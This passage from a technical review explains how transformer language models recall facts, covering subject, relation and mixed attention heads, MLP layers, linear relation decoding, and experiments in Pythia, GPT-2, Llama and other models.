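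Each head covers a limited category that doesn't exactly match S or R. Head 17 in layer 22 responds to basketball players but not footballers. Head 2 in layer 17 reads places more broadly and produced "USA" and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan, "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "England" for Stephen Hawking. The outputs aren't always facts about the subject. Head 17 in layer 17, which normally reads countries, gave "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because his surname is also the name of a country. The sports head in layer 21 gave "fight" for the Colosseum.

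Subject heads extract attributes of the subject mostly regardless of which attribute the prompt requests. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head adds substantially to the logit of "basketball", because the vector for Michael Jordan contains his sport. Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. The model still doesn't output "basketball", since no component driven by the word "country" adds to the logit of a sport.

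Misfiring would explain some of the wrong answers near the top of the model's ranking. "Paris" ranked third for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". On the prompt about the university where Stephen Hawking is a professor, "CBE", a British honour, ranked 31st out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. The Eiffel Tower example is weak evidence on its own, because France and Paris are so closely related that a head may be unable to read one without the other. The Hawking example is better, since an honour has nothing to do with naming a university.

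A stricter test would ask many different questions about the same subject. Chughtai and colleagues wanted to do this, but they found that the model could recall few facts about any one subject well enough for such a test. Their individual examples of misfiring are convincing, so the remaining uncertainty is how often misfiring happens across a broad range of facts.

### Linear relation decoding

For a fixed attention weight, what a subject head writes is a linear function of the subject's vector: double the vector and the output doubles. If heads like this do most of the work, the model's whole computation from subject to answer should be close to linear, and in 2023 another group found that it sometimes is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J.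 They approximated the model's route from subject to answer by

o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the vector at the last subject token in a middle layer, o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. They didn't train W. They took it from the model itself, by calculating how a small change in s changes o (the Jacobian) for eight example subjects and averaging the results. The factor β makes up for the fact that layer normalisation leads this calculation to underestimate the size of the change.

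They then measured how often the formula gave the same first answer token as the full model on new subjects, a rate they call faithfulness. For 48% of the relations, the two agreed on most subjects. Applying the same method to the raw embedding of the subject worked much less well, which again shows that enrichment matters. They also ran the formula backwards to find the change to a subject's vector that should produce a different answer, such as "guitar" in place of "trumpet" for Miles Davis, and these edits could control the model's output.

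The method failed for some relations. The model could often name a company's CEO, for instance, but no single map of this kind reproduced its answers. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found similar variation across relations in OLMo-3-7B, where the linear formula matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father.

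They also found that they could largely predict this spread without using the relation. For each type of subject, they calculated a linear readout from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name filled in, and noted how highly it ranked the answer the model gives to the specific question. Across 28 relations, that ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, and at 0.78 after they controlled for how common the answer tokens are and how many subjects share an answer. These correlations suggest that a relation decodes linearly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. The faithfulness figures are probably slightly too high, because they chose the settings of the linear formula on the same subjects that they scored.

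This fits well with subject heads that read the same attributes whatever the question, but it doesn't show that such heads are enough. Rohweder and colleagues found the correct answer among the readout's top five tokens for 71% of cities and their countries, but for only 42% of countries and their capitals, 12% of people and their occupations, and 1% of people and their fathers. A readout that ignores the relation seldom puts the requested attribute on top, so the model must use the relation somewhere.

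The relation could affect the linear formula Ws + b through W or through b. Suppose each head applies a fixed matrix to the subject representation s and scales the result by its attention weight, and the final position receives the sum over heads. If the relation changes the attention weights, it changes W, and the model reads the subject differently for different questions. If the weights stay the same, every question uses the same W, and only b, which doesn't depend on the subject, can favour countries over sports. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a separate W and b for each relation, so their results don't decide between these options. W also includes the effects of later MLP layers, which makes the options harder to tell apart.

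### Whether the relation selects what the heads read

Geva and colleagues argue that the final position uses the relation as a query to extract the matching attribute from the subject. The timing is consistent with this, as is the drop in extraction events when they blocked the relation tokens. But neither result isolates the relation's effect on what a head takes from the subject, because both would also appear if heads read the subject regardless of the relation and other heads raised the answers that fit the relation. Blocking the relation tokens would then remove the other heads' contribution, and the answer would no longer rank first in the layer's summed output.

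Chughtai and colleagues looked for that effect directly by varying the question and measuring how strongly subject heads attended to Michael Jordan. Head 17 in layer 22 attended to him strongly regardless of the question. Attention from other heads varied in ways the researchers couldn't interpret. Head 2 in layer 17 behaved as Geva and colleagues would predict, attending more when the question was about a country or a city. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving country attributes, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in the facts they studied.

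*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs small transformers that recall facts in different ways. One uses a separate attention head for each relation, and each head reads the subject only when its own relation appears in the prompt. Another spreads attention uniformly, and an MLP layer then selects the requested attribute. A trained model could use either method or a mixture.

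One way to try to answer the question is to check whether the information that heads take from the subject reveals the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* reports such results for four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A linear classifier predicted which of five relations a sentence expressed, based on the outputs of attention heads just before the model produced the answer. Its accuracy was about 90% with the complete outputs and about 65% with only the part that each head drew from the last token of the subject, compared with 20% by chance.

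The subject part carries some information about the relation, but this doesn't necessarily show selection. Knowing that the subject is a river already narrows down the relation a lot. The prompts also showed the model the whole sentence with blanks before asking it to fill them in, so the subject's vector could have included information about the relation before any head read it. This can't happen in the Colosseum prompt, because the subject comes before the relation.

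The strongest test so far is in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026). The study is mainly about how a year in the prompt selects between facts that change over time, but part of it measures how the relation affects reading from the subject. It used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. A typical prompt had five completed examples about other people and relations, followed by "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

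The researchers measured each head's attention from the final position to the last subject token. They measured it again after changing the relation, for example from "played for" to "was attending", and, in a separate run, after changing only the year. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation altered how attention to the subject was distributed across heads more than changing the year did.

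A shift in attention may not affect the answer, so the researchers also ablated the heads involved. They scored each head by how much more its attention to the subject changed with the relation than with the year. With five-fold cross-validation, they selected the top 10% of heads by this score on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. In the test prompts, they removed only what the selected heads moved from the last subject token to the final position. They then counted how often the model's top prediction, which was correct before the ablation, changed.

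| Model | Relation-sensitive heads | Matched random heads | Year-sensitive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 8–12% | 2–5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 8–12% | 2–5% |
| Ministral-8B | 52% | 8–12% | 2–5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% | 8–12% | 2–5% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover all four models together. The researchers took the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones and matched them by the size of the vector each head brought from the subject.

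This settles one part of the dispute for these models and prompts. Some heads read the subject in a way that depends strongly on the relation. Without the information that the most relation-dependent heads carry together, the model loses more than half of its correct answers, far more than it loses without the information from other heads in the same layers. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that relation-dependent reading is confined to a few heads and mostly unimportant.

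This experiment falls well short of showing that the relation picks out the one right attribute. Niwa and colleagues removed everything the heads brought from the subject, rather than undoing only the relation's effect on the heads' attention. A head whose attention to the subject rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the prompt asks about a team is relation-sensitive, but it would still read the subject, and perhaps contribute the wrong attribute, when the prompt asks about something else. The scoring also favours heads that already attend a lot to the subject, since their attention can change more. The matching should correct for this, but the controls had to come from the heads left over after selection. If the selected heads were the strongest readers in their layer, there may have been no equally strong ones to match them with.

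The studies also differ in their models, prompts and measurements. Pythia-2.8b is smaller than any of these four models, and larger models may be more selective. Niwa and colleagues' prompts all come from one English dataset, begin with a year, and ask about facts whose answers have changed over time, such as team membership. A model may need to read attributes more selectively to choose among a footballer's clubs than to name his sport. Chughtai and colleagues measured the direct contributions of single heads, while Niwa and colleagues removed a tenth of all heads at once and counted changed answers, which also captures the heads' effects on later layers.

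Both groups could be right if the relation affects subject heads to different degrees. Most heads would read a fixed category of attributes, and the relation would strengthen or weaken some of them without switching the rest off. An experiment could settle this by keeping the selected heads but giving them the attention weights they have under a different relation. If the model still ranked Ronaldo's club first, the selection would have to happen elsewhere, and the change in attention would be incidental. If the answer disappeared, the relation would be acting through attention, much as Geva and colleagues proposed.

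## Relation heads and the MLP layers at the final position

Subject heads write both "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, mostly regardless of the relation in the prompt, so other components must favour countries when the prompt is about a country. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads and MLP layers do this at the final position. Relation heads raise the logits of many answers that fit the relation, and their contribution to the correct answer comes almost entirely from the relation tokens. The MLP layers raise the logits of a still wider set of answers. Other researchers think these MLP layers do more, computing the answer from subject information that attention heads have moved to the final position.

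### What relation heads write

Chughtai and colleagues listed the tokens that the strongest relation heads raised most. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest head's top tokens were "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country". England ranked fifth, France eleventh and Germany sixteenth. The next strongest head raised words such as "abroad" and "overseas" most, and its highest-ranked country was France, in fourteenth place.

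The words a relation head raises don't match the relation exactly. When the prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the strongest relation head raised "soccer" and "tennis", but also "roles", "violin" and "bass". It seems to raise words for things people can play, and "basketball" ranked only 31st. Head 31 in layer 13 matters for both sports and countries. On 10,000 prompts from a larger dataset, its strongest outputs were words for places and positions. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it raises sports because a word like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, such as "basketball stadium", but they didn't test this.

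### How far relation heads ignore the subject

France could rank high on both lists because the subject is the Eiffel Tower, or because the heads raise France on every prompt. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by comparing the heads' outputs across subjects. Relation heads raised some countries, sports and cities more than others, but they raised much the same ones whatever the subject. Some of the small remaining variation comes from layer normalisation, whose divisor differs slightly between prompts.

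Stable direct contributions don't rule out an indirect effect, so the researchers also ran a patching experiment. They took the outputs of the top five relation heads on a prompt about one subject and inserted them into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. If the outputs carried information specific to Michael Jordan, for example, inserting them into a prompt about a tennis player should make the answer worse. For the relation "plays the sport of", performance didn't fall on average.

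The result for "is in the country of" was a little less clear. The probability of the right answer didn't fall on average, but the logit difference between the two subjects' answers shrank slightly. The swap also tended to help on answers the model had given a low probability, and the researchers suspect that it changed some signal of the model's confidence. Losses on some prompts and gains on others can average out to near zero, so this is decent evidence that the heads ignore the subject most of the time, and weaker evidence that they always do. Chughtai and colleagues did find relation heads that favour the right sport in the larger Pythia-6.9b.

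The classifiers in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (April 2026) identified the relation with about 90% accuracy when they received each attention head's contribution separately, and with 75 to 87% accuracy when they received the attention layer's output as a whole. Passing the separate contributions through the MLP layer didn't improve accuracy. The relation therefore seems easier to read from particular heads than from their sum, as one would expect if some heads specialise. However, separating the heads also gives the classifier many more numbers to choose from, which alone could account for some of the gain.

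The study also found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated its signal is in individual heads. This finding describes what a trained classifier can use, which might differ from what the model uses.

### What the MLP layers add

Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct contributions of all the MLP layers at the final position. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the tokens with the highest totals included "Niger", "Georgia", "Zimbabwe", "Haiti" and "Burk", which the researchers read as the start of Burkina Faso. France wasn't among the top fifty. For "England has the capital city of", the top tokens included "Budapest" and "Oslo" but not London. Across several relations, the MLP layers raised the right answer less than they raised the other answers the researchers checked. As with relation heads, the pattern hardly varied with the subject.

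The researchers don't know how the layers do this. The layers may respond to what the relation heads have just written, or use information about the relation directly.

The relation heads and the MLP layers at the final position both matter a good deal. Removing only their direct paths to the logits, so that later layers can't compensate, raises the model's loss. The table gives this loss (the average negative log probability of the right answer) and its percentage increase.

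| Relation | Loss of the full model | Rise without relation heads | Rise without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | 710% | 207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | 254% | 483% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | 503% | 714% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | 206% | 223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 11% | 189% |

For the country relation, removing the relation heads raises the loss from 0.51 to about 4.1. The typical probability of the right answer falls from about 60% to under 2%, even though these heads barely distinguish one country from another. For macronutrients, the relation heads hardly matter, so other components must be promoting words like "protein".

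Chughtai and colleagues also swapped all the MLP outputs at the final position between subjects. For "plays the sport of", performance again didn't fall on average. But for some other relations, the later computation depended on what the MLP layers had written about the particular subject. They don't explain these cases, and they claim to describe only part of what the MLP layers do.

### Neurons that respond to a relation

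If part of the model responds to the relation whatever the subject, it might be possible to find the neurons responsible and switch them off. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), using 12 relations and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They gave the models questions such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguished one relation's prompts from the other relations' prompts. For each relation, they set the 3,000 top-scoring neurons to zero, out of about 836,000 in the smaller model, and asked questions about 50 new subjects.

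Switching off the selected neurons notably reduced accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. None of the new subjects had appeared in the prompts used to find the neurons, so the neurons can't simply store the facts in those prompts. But accuracy reached zero only for the relation between landmarks and their countries in the larger model. For other relations it fell gradually, and with 50,000 neurons off, the smaller model still named about 20% of people's occupations correctly.

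Some of the side effects look like competition between kinds of answer. In the smaller model, switching off the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent, as would happen if those neurons push towards "Italy" when the answer is "Europe". In the larger model, the same step made answers about continents worse, so competition can't be the whole explanation. The larger model's neurons for a company's headquarters also overlapped with those for the concept of a city, so some of them may represent the type of answer.

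Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over all the tokens in a prompt, so a neuron could score highly by responding to the word "country" well before the final position. The experiment is evidence that models other than Pythia have relation-driven components, but it doesn't show that the neurons do what the MLP layers do at the final position.

### The serial account

In the account so far, subject heads, relation heads and MLP layers each promote a set of answers, and all of them promote the correct one. Two other studies instead describe a sequence, in which heads first move the subject to the final position and an MLP layer then maps it to the answer.

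Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied the logit lens to prompts that gave the capital of France as a single example and then asked for the capital of Poland. In the middle layers of GPT-2 medium, the top token at the final position was "Poland". At layer 19 it switched to "Warsaw" and stayed there. They compare this to a program that prepares an argument, Poland, and then applies a function to it. Models with up to 176 billion parameters showed a similar switch about two thirds of the way through their layers.

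Because the MLP layer made the switch from country to capital, Merullo and colleagues saved its output vector and inserted it into unrelated prompts. Each prompt repeated three random words and the name of a country, such as "China", so the model would normally continue by repeating "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last six MLP layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Over all the countries, the right capital moved from roughly tenth place to third, and it came first 21.3% of the time. A vector that capitalises lower-case words put the right answer first 53.5% of the time, and one that puts verbs into the past tense did so 7.8% of the time. For about 37% of the countries, the capital vector had no real effect. In GPT-J, only the capitalisation vector worked well.

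Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the components behind this sequence in the 12-layer GPT-2 small. They used 15 countries in 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is". Using activation patching, they found that head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 were the most helpful. Both heads attended mainly to the country and wrote its name at the final position. The more a head attended to the country, the more strongly its output pointed towards that name, with a correlation of 0.77 for the layer-9 head and 0.90 for the layer-10 head.

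They then asked what the MLP layers do with this. They approximated each MLP layer's output at the final position by

m ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂a₁₂ + vr

where the a's are the outputs of the twelve heads in that layer, r is the residual stream entering the layer, the w's and v are fitted numbers, and b is a fitted vector. A positive w means that the MLP layer amplifies what the head wrote, and a negative one means that it erases some of it. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these approximations barely changed the average logit of the right capital (13.08 against 13.15).

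In layer 9, the country-moving head had a fitted weight of 0.08, the highest of the thirteen weights. Lv and colleagues say that the MLP layer makes this head's output stand out. But 0.08 is a small amplification, so most of the effect must come from weakening other heads, one of which had a weight of −0.64.

The capital overtakes the country in layer 10, although projecting that MLP layer's output onto the vocabulary gives both words a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues found that the output's fixed part, b, turns the residual stream away from the country's name and towards the capital's. When they projected b onto the plane containing the two words' unembedding directions, its cosine similarity with the direction from country to capital was 0.946. Direct projection can therefore miss an MLP layer's effect, because the layer can change which word ranks higher without placing either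 one near the top of its own output.

The figure of 0.946 is less decisive than it looks, because a random direction in a plane would come that close about one time in ten. The same measure was only 0.361 for the layer's whole output, and in GPT-2 medium it reached 0.661 for the best layer's fixed part. The switch from country to capital is well established in these models, but the evidence that this one vector explains it is weaker.

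The last MLP layer makes the right answer less likely. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, the heads mostly attend to the first token and write common words to the residual stream, while the MLP layer pushes the stream towards an average of the training vocabulary. When Lv and colleagues countered both effects, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. They think the model learned this because training heavily penalizes confident errors.

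### Whether the two accounts conflict

The vector transplant fits the additive account surprisingly well, although it looks like the strongest evidence for the serial account. Apart from normalisation and the response of later heads, adding a fixed vector at the final position changes each token's logit by a fixed amount. The vector saved from the Poland prompt therefore adds the same amount to "Beijing" whether the prompt is about China or Poland. It can lift capitals above countries, but it can't match capitals to countries. If "Beijing" ends up ahead of "Warsaw" when the prompt mentions China, the residual stream must already have favoured "Beijing" over "Warsaw" before the vector was added, with "China" ahead of both.

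The same applies to Lv and colleagues' vector b, which is one vector for all fifteen countries. The MLP layers in Pythia-2.8b did something similar on the capital prompt, raising "Budapest" and "Oslo" for England.

On this reading, the preference for the right capital comes from the heads. Lv and colleagues' own results support this. When they projected the layer-9 head's output for a country onto the vocabulary, the correct capital appeared among the top five tokens, for some countries even when the head received only the raw embedding of the name. If a head writes both "France" and "Paris", with "France" stronger, and a later MLP layer favours cities over countries, the top-ranked token would switch from "France" to "Paris", as the logit lens shows. The top-ranked token can therefore change across layers even when the components' contributions simply add.

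Researchers still disagree about how much of the answer depends on an MLP layer responding to the particular subject. The transplanted vector can't respond to the subject, and it ranked the right capital first only a fifth of the time. Some of the failures may occur because GPT-2 medium probably doesn't know many capitals of small territories. Others could occur because the MLP normally looks up the capital from the subject, which a fixed vector can't reproduce. In the relations that Chughtai and colleagues left unexplained, swapping the MLP outputs between subjects did matter, so a lookup is possible there too.

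The prompts also differ in word order. Merullo and colleagues' questions and Lv and colleagues' main templates put the relation before the subject, so the model can already take "capital of" into account when it processes "France". It can't do this in the Colosseum prompt, where the subject comes first. Lv and colleagues also tested subject-first prompts, such as "France's capital is". The same two heads stayed important, and the cosine similarity for layer 10 was almost unchanged at 0.944. But the probability of the country's name at layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to about 5%, and the most common top token there was "located". The logit lens therefore shows a much weaker sign of the serial process when the subject comes first, although adding worked examples restored it.

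The type of relation may matter as well. Merullo and colleagues found the switch for one-to-one relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They didn't find it when GPT-2 medium named a country's language or a person's nationality. The model got more than 70% of these right, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. These relations are many-to-one, meaning that many subjects can share an answer, as many people share a nationality and many landmarks share a country. Of the ten relations in Chughtai and colleagues' dataset, only the one about capitals is one-to-one. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests a similar limit for analogies in a model's embeddings, where a single offset may not represent many-to-one relations. However, Lv and colleagues also found a version of the switch when GPT-2 small named a product's developer, which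 is generally a many-to-one relation, though with a lower cosine similarity of 0.635.

Merullo and colleagues guess that the model uses the serial route when early layers haven't enriched the subject. The heads can then only copy the subject's bare name to the final position, and the model has to apply the relation afterwards. If so, the two accounts would describe different cases, which one could test by checking whether the switch is strongest for subjects whose vectors don't yet reveal the answer. On existing evidence, the two accounts mostly describe the same kind of sum, and the open cases are those in which the MLP output depends on the subject.

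### Answers of the same kind

There are questions that a relation head can't help with if it ignores the subject. Suppose that one person was born in Paris and died in London, and another was born in London and died in Paris. Let the model's preference for "Paris" over "London" be the sum of a part that depends on the person, D, and a part that depends on the relation, E. To answer both questions about the first person, the model needs

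D₁ + E(born) > 0 and D₁ + E(died) < 0

which means that E(born) is greater than E(died). For the second person it needs

D₂ + E(born) < 0 and D₂ + E(died) > 0

which means the opposite. No choice of numbers satisfies both. Adding a push from the subject to a push from the relation works when the relation narrows the answer to a type, such as sports or countries, and fails when two relations have the same type of answer. In Chughtai and colleagues' dataset, no subject has two relations of that sort. Athletes have a sport, a league and a country, and landmarks have a city, a country and a continent. Their data couldn't have revealed a mechanism for picking between two cities.

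*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (May 2026) studies the harder case, where every relation draws its answers from the same set, using small transformers and invented facts. It proves that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts if each subject's embedding has a separate block of numbers for each relation, containing that relation's answer. The model then only needs to select the right block, using either a small MLP or one head per relation. In the MLP version, neurons with a threshold can let through the block for the relation in the prompt and hold the others at zero.

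For R relations and N subjects, the embedding has length 6R log N + 1 in the version with an MLP and is slightly longer in the version with heads. Its length grows linearly with the number of relations but only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

Trained models of this kind arrived at something similar. When the researchers froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings for a new set of facts, the MLP picked out the right answers without further training. It had learned how to select a block and stored none of the facts itself. This differs from both accounts of real models above, in which the MLP layers either raise a whole type of answer or add the same vector for every subject. Here the MLP's output would change completely from one subject to the next.

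One could therefore look for such selection in a real model by repeating Chughtai and colleagues' swap of MLP outputs with pairs of relations like birthplace and place of death. If an MLP layer does the selecting, inserting its output from another person's prompt should bring in that person's city. If relation-specific heads do it, the MLP swap should matter much less, and swapping the heads' outputs should cause the damage instead.

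## Mixed heads and subject information on the relation tokens

Mixed heads fall between subject heads and relation heads, drawing substantially on both the subject and the relation in the prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads that contributed most to the correct sport were mixed, as were four of the top ten for countries. Removing the direct path from the mixed heads to the logits raised the loss by 346% for sports and 375% for countries. For sports, this increase was larger than the one from removing the relation heads.

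Chughtai and colleagues argue that a mixed head makes two separate additions, one from the subject and one from the relation. This is simpler than reading the question and then fetching the matching attribute from the subject.

### One head, two additions

Chughtai and colleagues used attribution by source token to split the output of head 15 in layer 22 on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Through this head, the subject tokens added 0.397 and the relation tokens added 1.026 to the logit of "basketball". The reported total is 1.427, and the remaining 0.004 presumably comes from the word "Fact:" and rounding.

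The relation tokens alone contributed 1.082 to "games" and 0.06 less to "basketball", which ranked second. The rest of the prompt added about 0.40 to "basketball" but only about 0.27 to "games", bringing the head's total for "games" to 1.354. The total for "basketball" was 0.07 higher.

The table gives the same head's contributions to the right sport for three athletes.

| Subject | Right sport | From the subject tokens | From the relation tokens | Total |
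|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| Mike Trout | baseball | 0.522 | 0.603 | 1.127 |
| Tom Brady | football | 0.893 | 0.561 | 1.456 |

The relation tokens' contribution varies a good deal between athletes, even though the relation is the same. They supplied about 72% of the push towards "basketball" but only 39% of the push towards "football".

The two additions are separate terms in the sum, but they share one set of attention weights. Those weights add up to one, so a head that attends more to "sport" has less attention left for "Michael Jordan". The wording of the question can therefore change how much the subject contributes, even though the information at the subject stays the same.

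Some mixed heads don't favour the answer from either the subject tokens or the relation tokens. Head 30 in layer 17 seems to specialise in players and things people play, and for all three athletes it raised "players" more than any other word overall. For Michael Jordan, "basketball" ranked 24th among the words it wrote from the subject tokens and 44th among those from the relation tokens. It still added 0.782 to the logit of "basketball", but more than twice as much to "players".

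### Why the relation tokens favour the right answer

The words "plays the sport of" are the same in all three prompts. If their vectors held information only about the relation, head 15 in layer 22 should have raised much the same sport from those tokens each time. Instead, it raised basketball most for Jordan, baseball for Trout and football for Brady.

This is probably because the relation tokens come after the subject, so heads in earlier layers can copy information about the subject onto them. By layer 22, the vector at "sport" may already contain something that favours "basketball", which the head then reads. Chughtai and colleagues call this subject-to-relation propagation. Because the subject comes first in these prompts, information about the relation can't move back to the subject tokens. The relation therefore affects the subject side of the split only through the attention weights,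 while the relation side mixes information about both.

To test this, the researchers blocked attention to the subject from every relation token except the last, then checked where the right answer ranked among the words that a mixed head wrote from the relation tokens. For head 15 in layer 22, "football" fell from first to tenth for Tom Brady and "baseball" fell from second to fourth for Mike Trout, but "basketball" rose from second to first for Michael Jordan. Across six heads and three prompts each, the right answer fell in 11 of 18 cases, kept its rank in four and rose in three. The median drop was two places. The average was 167, but nearly all of that came from one head on the Taj Mahal prompt, where "India" already ranked below 22,000th.

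This is fairly weak evidence for Pythia-2.8b, although the test may understate the effect because it still let the last relation token, "of", attend to the subject. If a mixed head attends partly to "of", any subject information that earlier heads wrote there counts as coming from the relation.

The result is clearer in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. Head 6 in layer 26 attended only to the relation tokens, yet it raised the score for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens, the head raised the same set of sports for every player, without favouring the right one. They think a subject head normally copies an extra push for one sport onto the word "sport", and head 6 receives this along with a general push towards sports.

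The knockout is good evidence that the information moves from the subject to the relation tokens, but it doesn't identify the heads that carry it. The researchers don't report the size of the effect and describe it only for sports. They suggest that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits than those they found in Pythia-2.8b.

### Recall at the relation tokens

Once information about the subject is on the relation tokens, MLP layers there can respond to the subject and the relation together, in a second round of recall. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found signs of this in Llama2-7B, using 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is".

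Their method, logit flow, scores individual neurons. They scored each late neuron by how much adding its output to its layer's input raised the log probability of the answer. Earlier MLP neurons rarely write the answer directly, so the researchers scored them by how strongly they activated the 300 most important neurons in the attention heads. The high-scoring neurons clustered at the subject, the relation and the final position. At the subject, they matched the enrichment and extraction steps that Geva and colleagues described, roughly in layers 7 to 20. The same two steps appeared at the relation and final positions in roughly layers 20 to 31, where MLP neurons add information that depends on both subject and relation, and attention and MLP neurons then extract the answer.

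The vector at "Mozart's" can hold both "Maria" and "Leopold", the names of his mother and father, but it can't favour the correct one. Yu and colleagues projected the residual stream at each position and compared the logits of the right and wrong parent. The difference was small in every layer at the subject, but rose sharply from around layers 19 to 20 at the relation and final positions.

This could be how a model chooses between answers of the same kind, such as two cities, which a fixed push from the relation can't do. But the parents are an easier case than two cities, because the word "mother" favours women's names. "Maria" is also a plausible next word after "Mozart's mother", so some of its lead at that token may come from ordinary next-word prediction. Yu and colleagues also ran activation patching, which gave the relation position less weight than the subject and final positions.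 They think this is because patching doesn't separate MLP outputs from attention outputs, but it may also mean that most of the information goes directly from the subject to the final position.

Better evidence that the model uses information stored on a relation token comes from questions where using it causes an error. Yu and colleagues gave Llama2-7B 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is "Leopold". The model preferred the right person in 52.3% of cases and the intermediate one, here "Maria", in 42.4%. The vector at "mother" is the same as in the simpler question about Mozart's mother, so its late layers already favour "Maria". In activation patching, this position had an importance of 5.43% when the model wrongly gave the intermediate person and 1.66% when it was right. In Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 18.00% and 4.98%.

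Yu and colleagues think the model extracts "Maria" from this token too late, when few layers remain to look up her husband. Their remedy, back attention, lets an early layer attend to the late-layer vectors from a first pass through the model. The model then runs again with the result added. They trained this component at layer 6, and on the Mozart prompt it took information mainly from layers 27 to 30 at "mother". Accuracy on a set of two-step questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama3.1-8B. The 8.8% baseline had no extra training, so some of the gain may come from the training.

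### A kind of component or a region on a scale

Heads range from those that read almost entirely from the subject to those that read almost entirely from the relation. The evidence favours treating "mixed heads" as the middle of this range, with boundaries set by an arbitrary cut-off of ten.

Head 8 in layer 26 of Pythia-2.8b is classed as mixed, but that classification depends heavily on averaging over prompts. For the Eiffel Tower, the head added 1.815 to the logit of "France" from the subject tokens and 0.086 from the relation tokens, a ratio of 21. For the Colosseum, it added 0.963 and 0.109 to the logit of "Italy", a ratio of about 9. For the Taj Mahal, the word it raised most was "Paris", by about 0.2. Classified one prompt at a time, it would be a subject head for the Eiffel Tower and a mixed head for the Colosseum.

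Under the sorting rule, the head in Pythia-6.9b also counts as a relation head, although its output depended on the player until the researchers cut the link between the relation and the subject.

Heads aren't limited to one topic either. In Chughtai and colleagues' test on 10,000 prompts from a larger dataset, the words that head 15 in layer 22 raised most included "football" and "basketball", but also "television", "payment" and "cameras". Head 9 in layer 21, a subject head that extracts athletes' sports, also raised "beer", "guns" and "stocks".

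A single head may be the wrong unit to classify. Chughtai and colleagues began their project by looking for attention head superposition, in which a group of heads performs more tasks than it has heads. Suppose that one head writes A + 2B − 2C and another writes A − 2B + 2C, where A, B and C are three possible answers. If both heads are active, the sum is 2A. If only the first is active, B wins, and if only the second is active, C wins. The two heads together perform three tasks, and studying either one alone would not reveal its role. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the relation affected attention too little in their models for superposition to explain factual recall. The idea may deserve another look, since Niwa and colleagues found in 2026 that the relation substantially changes which heads read from the subject in larger models.

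Other groups have also found that heads overlap in function. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports that heads attending to both subject and relation usually behave like mover heads, which carry subject information to the final position. Ablating a mover head raised the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", as expected if the remaining signal came mostly from the relation. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied a different task, contextual entrainment, in which models favour words that have appeared in the prompt. Its searches for heads specific to one relation returned different sets, but a shared group of heads recurred across them, with smaller variations between relations.

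If these classes were fixed kinds of component, one might also expect heads to keep their roles during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B through 40 snapshots from roughly the first third of pre-training, plus the finished model. They traced which heads contributed to each predicted token and sorted the heads by how widely they did so. General heads contributed to predictions across whole sentences, entity heads to the subject and the answer, relation-answer heads to the answers for one relation, and fact-answer heads to the answers for individual facts. These roles depend on which predictions a head contributes to, not which tokens it reads from, so they don't correspond to subject, relation and mixed heads.

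The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423. From one snapshot to the next, general heads kept their role 95% of the time, relation-answer heads 72% and fact-answer heads 48%. Fact-answer heads that changed role most often became inactive or turned into relation-answer heads.

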